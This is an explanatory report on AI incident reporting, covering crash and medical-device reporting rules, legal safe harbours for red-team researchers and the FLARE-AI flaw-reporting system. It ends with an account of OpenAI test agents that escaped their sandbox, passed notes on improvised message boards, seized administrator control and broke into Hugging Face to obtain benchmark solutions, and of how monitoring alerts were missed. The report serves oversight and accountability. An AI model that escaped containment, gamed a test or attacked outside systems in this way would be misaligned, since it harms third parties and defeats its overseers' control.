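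ATLAS is growing quickly as attackers turn to agents. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, but it offers little on failures like Replit's, which involved no attacker.

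MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme holds information that companies won't publish. MITRE says anyone can submit an incident, but only trusted contributors receive the anonymised records. MITRE CTID (2024) explains that useful details include the affected AI components, the attacker and how the incident was detected. The scheme builds on STIX, a standard format that security software can already read. Restricting access probably makes companies more willing to contribute, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the analysis or learning which companies keep having the same problem.

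Safety failures and security flaws can't be kept in entirely separate databases. The OECD has published a recommendation for extra security fields in incident reports and a clear route for passing safety incidents to security staff, because at first nobody may know whether an incident reveals a vulnerability. If an agent can delete a database by mistake, an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so.

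A person who finds such a flaw may therefore need to tell several developers and databases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI, an open-source system intended to send one report to all of them. In the demonstration version, only some of the recipients had agreed to accept its reports.

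## Compulsory crash and medical device reports in the United States

The databases of AI failures depend largely on what companies, journalists and researchers choose to publish, but American law requires companies to report some incidents involving two kinds of product. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls of unsafe cars, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, some of which now contain AI.

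### Which crashes companies must report

In September 2026 a car rear-ended a Waymo taxi that was driving itself and had stopped at a red light in Atlanta. A passenger in the taxi alleged a moderate injury, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, which appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo had to report the crash under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which applies to a list of carmakers, suppliers and fleet operators. The list had 108 companies in 2021, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*, and 106 in May 2026.

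The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as Waymo's, does all the driving, though often only in certain places or conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a customer or a news story, even if it has not verified the account.

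The table gives the deadlines in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
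| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

Waymo filed the Atlanta crash as a monthly report. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

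These rules took effect in June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update the report. They also had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however slight, and file monthly even when they had nothing to report. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up.

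NHTSA has kept the rules unchanged since then and plans to turn them into a permanent regulation. The current order otherwise expires in April 2028. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA rejected requests to add near misses because reporting them would increase the burden on companies.

That decision leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a collision. Waymo's taxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing. A child could have been crossing, but Waymo reported no collisions, so the order did not require a report. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began to examine on 6 November 2026 whether the fix had worked in 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix.

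A series of crash reports can reveal a pattern. NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, another company on its list, in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes. Some of the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to stop for slow ones. In August Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The order probably helped NHTSA find the crashes, though the agency also looks for them in complaints, police reports and the news.

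### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports in spreadsheets that it updates monthly. They give the company, the vehicle model, the month, the road conditions, the worst alleged injury and a narrative. The agency removes personal details and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. These are among the most useful fields for research. Without the version, for example, outside researchers can't tell whether crashes stopped after a software update.

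The Atlanta report replaces the day and the street names with placeholders, which does little harm, but other reports are redacted much more heavily. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found redactions in nearly all the narratives studied, and some companies had withheld the entire text. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem about deaths in which Tesla's systems were reportedly in use.

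There are more reports than crashes. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) counted 3,773 reports about automated driving systems up to August 2026. After removing old versions, duplicates, crashes in parking lots and cases where the system was not in use, Jang had 2,668 separate crashes. For Level 2 systems, NHTSA expects about 3,704 initial reports a year, which it says matches what it has received under the new rules.

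The Level 2 figures are much less complete. Most of these cars belong to private owners, and a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose cars automatically transmit crash data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Ranking carmakers by number of reports would therefore penalise those with the best monitoring.

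### Calculating a crash rate

The order does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive. NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and in May 2026 the agency declined to add a mileage requirement. It can still ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

Researchers therefore have to find the mileage needed to calculate crash rates elsewhere. Waymo publishes its own figure, 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Other companies publish little or nothing. State regulators have sometimes provided mileage data, but it also came from the companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), for example, used mileage that Waymo and Cruise, then its main rival, had reported to California's utilities commission.

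Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. Their study, submitted to a journal, compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. They began with 1,692 reports of 977 separate incidents, then excluded 241 because the incident happened off public roads, was not really a crash or involved a human driving, or because the narrative was missing.

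That left 736 crashes, many of them trivial. Human drivers rarely tell the police about a scratched bumper, so comparing every robotaxi crash with police records would make robotaxis look far more dangerous than they are. The three researchers read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a human driver.

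For human drivers, Teoh and colleagues took police records and federal mileage estimates from the same urban areas. They left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. The rates per million miles are:

Waymo: 64 ÷ 50 = 1.28

Human drivers: 900,509 ÷ 222,000 = 4.06

Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of crashes causing injury was 81 percent lower.

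Two peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's own researchers found lower crash rates for Waymo than for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for human drivers. But it covered only 7.14 million miles of Waymo driving, so the Waymo figure represents about three crashes. The follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found that the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

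### Objections to the comparison

The insurance institute's result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers thought the police would hear about. If they had counted only the 25 Waymo crashes they marked "yes", the rate would have been 0.50 crashes per million miles, 88 percent below the human rate. If they had counted all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample, the rate would have been 7.44, or 83 percent above the human rate.

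Neither extreme is a fair comparison, but the researchers' judgements can be checked against the police involvement recorded in the reports. Across all companies, 16 percent of the crashes they marked "no" had some recorded police involvement. If that share also applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, adding those crashes would raise Waymo's rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44 percent below the human rate. Teoh and colleagues think their method instead counts too many crashes, because many of those they included had no recorded police involvement. Waymo's crash rate appears to be lower than the human rate, but the size of the difference is less certain than the confidence interval suggests.

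Empty cars also make driverless taxis look safer in the injury comparison. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved a taxi with nobody inside. Jang found that 66 percent of comparable crashes involving human drivers injured someone, compared with 28 percent of driverless crashes. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars explained about two-fifths of the difference. Empty taxis do mean fewer people can be hurt, but their crashes don't show how safe a passenger would be.

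The roads also differed, with nearly half of Waymo's crashes happening where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because neither source broke down its mileage by speed limit. They also stress that the results apply only to Waymo in the places they studied. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 3 percent higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

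The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for deciding whether replacing today's drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce crashes, but a robotaxi could beat it and still make mistakes that a careful driver would avoid.

### Research that needs no mileage

Researchers can study what kinds of crash the vehicles of every company on the list have, instead of how often they crash. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the narratives into the categories that NHTSA uses for crashes of human-driven vehicles. Automated vehicles had proportionally fewer single-vehicle crashes and fewer crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path.

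Jang compared how often automated vehicles rear-ended other vehicles in serious crashes with how often other vehicles rear-ended them. The ratio was 0.121, or about one to eight. For human drivers it is one to one, because every rear-end crash between two cars has one car that hits and one that is hit. The method assumes that the number of times a vehicle is hit reflects how much it is on the road. If automated vehicles get hit because they brake abruptly, the ratio makes them look safer than they are.

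Since the June 2025 changes, the order no longer covers minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated one, but it still covers those in which the automated vehicle hits the other. Someone who compared all the reports from before and after the changes could conclude that automated vehicles had become more aggressive, when only the rules had changed. Jang's rear-end figure avoids this problem because it includes only crashes that caused injury, a tow or an airbag deployment.

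Jang found two other ways to misread the crash reports. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of an empty car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "none" returns almost only Waymo crashes. Fleet operators tow cars even for minor sensor damage, so a tow is a poor sign of severity.

A more serious weakness of the narratives is that the companies write them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle. The language model, given only the narratives, identified this in seven of them. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end analysis.

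### What Cruise left out of its report

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

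Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and had lost track of the woman. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, but not when a person is under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and not driven on without checking.

By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day Cruise staff met NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles separately. They tried to play a video of the whole event over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise's one-day report to NHTSA and its ten-day update also omitted the dragging. The California department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown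 the department the whole video on 3 October.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. In January 2024 the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to review its conduct, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. It said the evidence did not establish that employees had intended to deceive regulators.

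Cruise's penalties were small for a company of its size. It agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to the Justice Department that it filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deal to avoid prosecution. Losing its permits and the public's trust harmed the company far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

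The reporting duty contributed almost nothing to the discovery of the dragging. Regulators would have heard of the crash anyway, because police and firefighters were at the scene. The compulsory report omitted the dragging, the most important fact, which came to light through the video. The duty was more useful afterwards, because prosecutors and NHTSA could punish the specific omission in the written report.

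A better form might have made it harder for Cruise to omit the dragging. NHTSA's form has a separate field for what the vehicle was doing before the crash, but leaves what it did afterwards to the narrative. If the form had asked whether the vehicle moved again after the impact, Cruise would have had to disclose the dragging or lie outright. Requiring the video with the report would have been better still. In May 2026 NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification of reports, partly because verification would delay them, but a company can send a video as quickly as a form.

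NHTSA can use a report as the basis for a recall or a fine, so a company has reason to write it defensively. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes this conflict between learning and accountability. The National Transportation Safety Board largely avoids the conflict but investigates only a few cases.

### Medical devices that make wrong predictions

The FDA collects reports of medical device problems in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). It covers devices ranging from pacemakers to software that reads scans, and receives more than two million reports a year. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals must report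 deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

MAUDE is broader than NHTSA's order in one respect, because it includes malfunctions that hurt nobody. But reporting to it takes more judgement, because a device manufacturer has to decide whether its product may have contributed to a patient's injury, whereas a carmaker needs to know only that a crash happened and that the system was in use. Whether an AI system contributed to an injury is often the hardest thing to establish.

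In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on a set of 823 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared. A handful of products, including a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for nearly all the reports. Most of the other devices had none.

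Those devices were not necessarily safe. Some may have had few users, and MAUDE does not record how often anyone uses a device, so researchers cannot calculate failure rates from its data alone. Babic and colleagues also found that many reports lacked basic information, such as when or where the event happened. An investigator could not use such a report to check whether a problem began after a software update or affected only one hospital.

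The form works best when a device visibly breaks. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has cracked, name the part and send the pump back. But when software overlooks a tumour on a scan, people who trust the software have no sign that it failed. A doctor may discover the tumour a year later and never connect it with the earlier reading. A radiologist who notices the error at once will probably just correct it, and has little reason to fill in a form.

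A wrong prediction may not count as a malfunction. FDA rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and diagnostic software can make some errors while still meeting its specifications. Suppose a manufacturer specifies that its software detects 90 percent of tumours. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, it should miss about 100. If it detects only 70 percent at a hospital whose patients or scanners differ from those in its training data, it will miss about 300. The 200 additional misses show that something is wrong, but nobody can tell from a single patient's report whether that patient's tumour was one of them.

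Babic and colleagues argue that MAUDE is poorly suited to problems of this kind, including gradual changes in patients or medical practice that make a model less accurate. A hospital could detect these problems by regularly comparing the software's predictions, including correct ones, with later diagnoses. This would also supply the denominator that MAUDE lacks, but it requires hospitals to follow up patients whose scans the software had passed as normal.

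## Legal protection for outside researchers who find flaws

Crash and device reports depend on someone noticing that a product went wrong. Outside researchers can find a flaw before it hurts anyone by trying to make an AI system misbehave, but companies' terms of service often forbid such tests. For example, the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that companies did not let researchers test whether someone could manipulate ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini into threatening national security.

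### What a researcher risks

In January 2024 the artist Reid Southen and Gary Marcus published evidence that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Southen lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had difficulty opening new accounts because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

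*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which Southen co-authored, describes the case and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection also suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper leaves out most details of these suspensions to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge whether the companies had good reasons.

Losing an account can also end a researcher's other projects, because they often depend on the same model. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder tests, or shared their findings only with close contacts, to avoid trouble. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway. It leaves out anyone too worried to start, so nobody knows how much research the rules have prevented.

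A company could also sue. Breaking the terms of service may be a breach of contract, and two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Some violations of either law are crimes.

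It is unclear how far these laws apply to someone who only types unusual requests into a chatbot. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to build its case. This shows that a developer may call this kind of testing hacking when the results are damaging, though it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a university researcher who wasn't suing it.

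Researchers can avoid some of these problems by downloading an open model and testing it on their own computers, which is partly why Meta's Llama models were popular. But the results may not apply to the closed systems that most people use.

### Separate promises about lawsuits and accounts

A safe harbour is a promise, in law or contract, not to punish people who investigate or report in good faith under stated conditions. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two safe harbours, one against lawsuits and one against loss of account access, because researchers can lose their accounts even if nobody sues them.

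| | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Protects against | Lawsuits by the company | Suspension and other account penalties |
| Main promise | Treat good-faith research as authorised and waive any terms that forbid it | Make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts |
| Further promises | Make the researcher's good faith known if someone else sues | Review access requests independently, hear appeals and restore wrongly suspended accounts |

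In return, researchers would test only the systems a company had opened to them and avoid harming users. If they came across private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The protection would cover research into any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids. Existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as a flaw that lets someone into another person's account. They gave little protection to a researcher who showed that a chatbot would produce hate speech.

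Longpre and colleagues also insist that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved the right to make that judgment alone. A researcher who has embarrassed a company can't rely on its promise of protection if the company can withdraw it by calling the research malicious.

For the technical safe harbour, universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Companies that refused to share control over access could instead run a transparent appeals process for suspended accounts.

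### What companies have adopted

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the proposal, notes that none of the seven leading developers it assessed offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI had moved furthest, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft. The second phrase might not cover an artist like Southen, who doesn't work at a university.

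On 20 January 2026, HackerOne launched a broader safe harbour that covers AI research. HackerOne runs bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Its earlier safe harbour, from 2022, covers security research. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the new one also covers tests of unintended outputs and of ways around a model's safety rules. A company that adopts it may not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and can't withdraw the protection afterwards. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that adopting companies also agree to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work.

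HackerOne turns on its security safe harbour by default for new customers, but they must opt in to its AI safe harbour. Opting in doesn't change which systems outsiders may test, so a company could display the badge and still exclude its newest model.

No major developer appears to have adopted the whole 2024 proposal. CyberScoop found in early 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic closely controlled their own programmes. OpenAI selects the outside testers in its network and commissions their work, which for some amounts to as little as five to ten hours a year. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic protects people who test solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and asks them to coordinate the timing of publication with the company. Testers can find flaws under these arrangements, but the companies still have a large say in who looks for them and where.

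### How one flaw would reach several developers

Legal protection lets researchers look for flaws, but it doesn't ensure that everyone who needs to know about a flaw is told. To address this, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) proposed a standard flaw report, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a coordinating body to pass reports to every affected developer. The reporting system FLARE-AI puts much of this into practice.

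Suppose a researcher finds that one kind of request makes three companies' chatbots ignore their safety rules. At present, the researcher would probably have to fill in three different forms to report the flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

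The rules on what to report also differ. Google recognises four categories of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three and redirects complaints about content. If the researcher gave up after telling one company, the other two might never hear of the flaw. There is little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors.

With FLARE-AI, the researcher would first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The answers here are no, yes and no, so the form adds questions about malicious use. A yes to the third question would have ended the report and directed the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.

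The researcher then describes the flaw and identifies the systems affected. Developers told the FLARE-AI team that they need to know the model's version and how the researcher accessed it, because the same model may behave differently on a website than inside another company's product. Only six fields are required, though a full report can have up to 30.

FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. The researcher can download the file, or send it to the three developers, incident databases and a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which already handles software flaws that affect several companies.

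Each developer would try to reproduce the flaw and repair it. The coordinator's job is harder, because the three companies would need to agree on a publication date. If one announced its repair at once, attackers could try the same request on the other two. The companies may also worry that discussing their products with competitors could break antitrust law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill to reassure companies that legitimate cooperation on AI security is allowed.

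A fourth company's chatbot might have the same flaw. FLARE-AI chooses recipients mainly from the systems the researcher names, so it would probably not notify a company whose product the researcher never tested. A human coordinator could ask that company to check for the flaw.

The design of FLARE-AI draws on advice from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have tested prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI can't stop a company from suing or suspending someone who files a report.

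### What governments have done

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. A researcher who checks whether a recruitment chatbot favours men is looking for bias rather than a security flaw. HackerOne (2025) warned the White House's science office that the policy doesn't explicitly cover such work, and has asked the department to amend it. CyberScoop reported no further guidance by early 2026. Even a broader policy would apply only to federal prosecutors, so companies could still sue.

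Researchers also sought protection under copyright law. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the US Copyright Office, can grant temporary exemptions from Section 1201. In the 2024 round, researchers requested one for studying the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including biased or sexually explicit outputs. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported the idea, but the Librarian denied the exemption.

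Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Copyright Office, argued that the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their platforms, not from Section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. Her reasoning is sound for account suspensions, since an exemption from copyright law would not have given Southen an account back.

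The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Office also said in its refusal that common AI research techniques do not, by themselves, violate Section 1201. A researcher accused of breaking the law could cite that view, although a specific exemption would offer firmer protection.

For the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office said in October 2026 that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The exemption for good-faith security research should therefore last until October 2030, but it doesn't cover the wider research that the 2024 petition described. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit their first evidence.

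American states have concentrated on developers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of ten state bills on frontier AI. Michigan's bill would tell developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model carries out or assists. A researcher who uses a model to look for weaknesses in a system can resemble an attacker, and a cautious developer might close the researcher's account. In Latvia, the defence ministry finished consulting the public in August 2026 on adding a safe harbour for researchers to the national cybersecurity law, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

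Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act instead requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society. Researchers could use the data to trace how a social network spreads deepfakes. But the article gives no general permission to probe a chatbot for flaws, and many AI systems aren't part of a platform large enough to be covered.

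### The case against broad protection

Under the 2024 safe harbour proposal, legal protection would depend on what people did, so malicious users could not get it just by calling themselves researchers. Anyone who stole data or hurt users would have broken the conditions and could still be sued. The present rules deter honest researchers from studying weaknesses that criminals exploit anyway.

This answer works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions. A court can examine the evidence afterwards, but if a supposed researcher is using a model to prepare a real cyberattack, the damage may be done before anyone reviews the case. Approving researchers in advance reduces that danger but favours people backed by respectable institutions. Appeals are open to more people, but an honest researcher may lose weeks of work waiting for a decision. A sensible compromise would be to require advance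 approval only for the most dangerous tests and rely on appeals for the rest.

Researchers might also publish methods that others could use to cause harm. The usual reply is that they would have to keep the details secret while the company made repairs. But the 90-day period comes from ordinary software, and a model's bad tendencies can take longer to fix than a security hole. For especially dangerous flaws, it would be safer to disclose that the problem exists and withhold the method until the repair works.

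Wider sharing creates a security risk. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports, which would be an obvious target, but every recipient gets a copy, and an attacker needs to breach only one recipient to steal it. The researcher and the coordinator should therefore send full details only to those who can repair the flaw, and a summary to everyone else.

Finally, easier reporting could overwhelm companies with poor reports. Someone who mistakes an ordinary wrong answer for a serious flaw could send the same complaint to dozens of organisations, each of which would have to read it. Among the experts the FLARE-AI team consulted, researchers wanted a short form, while recipients wanted more detail. The early questions and standard format should speed up sorting, but six compulsory fields won't keep out many careless reports. Companies could give priority to reports that include steps to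 reproduce the flaw, but they would still need staff to check the others, because a member of the public who has found a real danger may not know how to reproduce it.

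## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

Safe harbours protect researchers who test publicly available products, but they do not give researchers access to unreleased models. In July 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing internally led a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Outsiders could study the reasoning of the AI agents involved only if OpenAI showed them its records. OpenAI gave three people access for six days, on terms that it largely controlled.

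### From the disclosure back to the first warnings

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an "autonomous AI agent system" that had entered part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events and informed law enforcement, but it did not know which model was behind the attack.

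Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were its own. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and others on a more capable unreleased one. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with some safeguards switched off. In each task, the agent is told about a weakness in a piece of software and has to use it to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to this first account, the agents had broken out and attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions.

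On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report that traced the behaviour back to May, when agents in training had begun to leave one another notes on a shared server that supplied their software packages. The dates below are OpenAI's.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time an internal team notices the notes and the internet access |
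| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The server fails under the agents' activity; OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the messages, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials exposed online |
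| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend because the responders had already connected the suspicious traffic to ExploitGym and to an improvised message board. When the server failed a week later, OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used to take control of it, but the leaders of the response did not realise that the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

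OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should" have done so.

Even the alert of 19 July came from the agents' attack on OpenAI's own research systems, not from their activity at Hugging Face, which had locked them out six days earlier. In OpenAI's systems, the agents had gained administrator control of a group of computers.

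### Three investigators and six days

Two of the three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that they planned a two-day visit to OpenAI at the end of July and returned for two more two-day visits in August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

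The investigators' main evidence was a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then added about 200. On the second visit, the investigators tested whether this set was complete by drawing messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, and a larger check suggested that the set held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

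OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 more transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the board. This brought the collection to about 1,300. This time the investigators took 100 random messages and traced 99 to an agent in the collection, though for six of those they could not find the exact action. They estimated that the collection covered a little over 90 percent of the board's activity.

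This check is the part of the investigation most worth copying. A company can unintentionally hand over a misleading selection of records, and an outsider who reads only that selection cannot notice. The investigators noticed because they compared it with a second set of records. OpenAI supplied both sets, so the check would not have caught a company that altered both. It still changed the investigation, because most of the final analysis rests on transcripts that OpenAI did not provide until the third visit.

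OpenAI also chose the period that the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all their records date from 7 July or later, which may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the scope as 7 to 13 July. Either period leaves out the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that ended on 19 July.

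Within that period the investigators agreed to answer seven questions. They covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the question about ExploitGym. The investigators agreed not to examine:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
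- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the break-in had spread
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs

OpenAI could remove any information from the published report that was not already public. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the investigators' private report to the company. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators kept the right to state on the first page whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that were not marked in the text, and they stated that it had not. Readers therefore rely on the investigators' judgment of what is important rather than OpenAI's.

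### What the agents did and why

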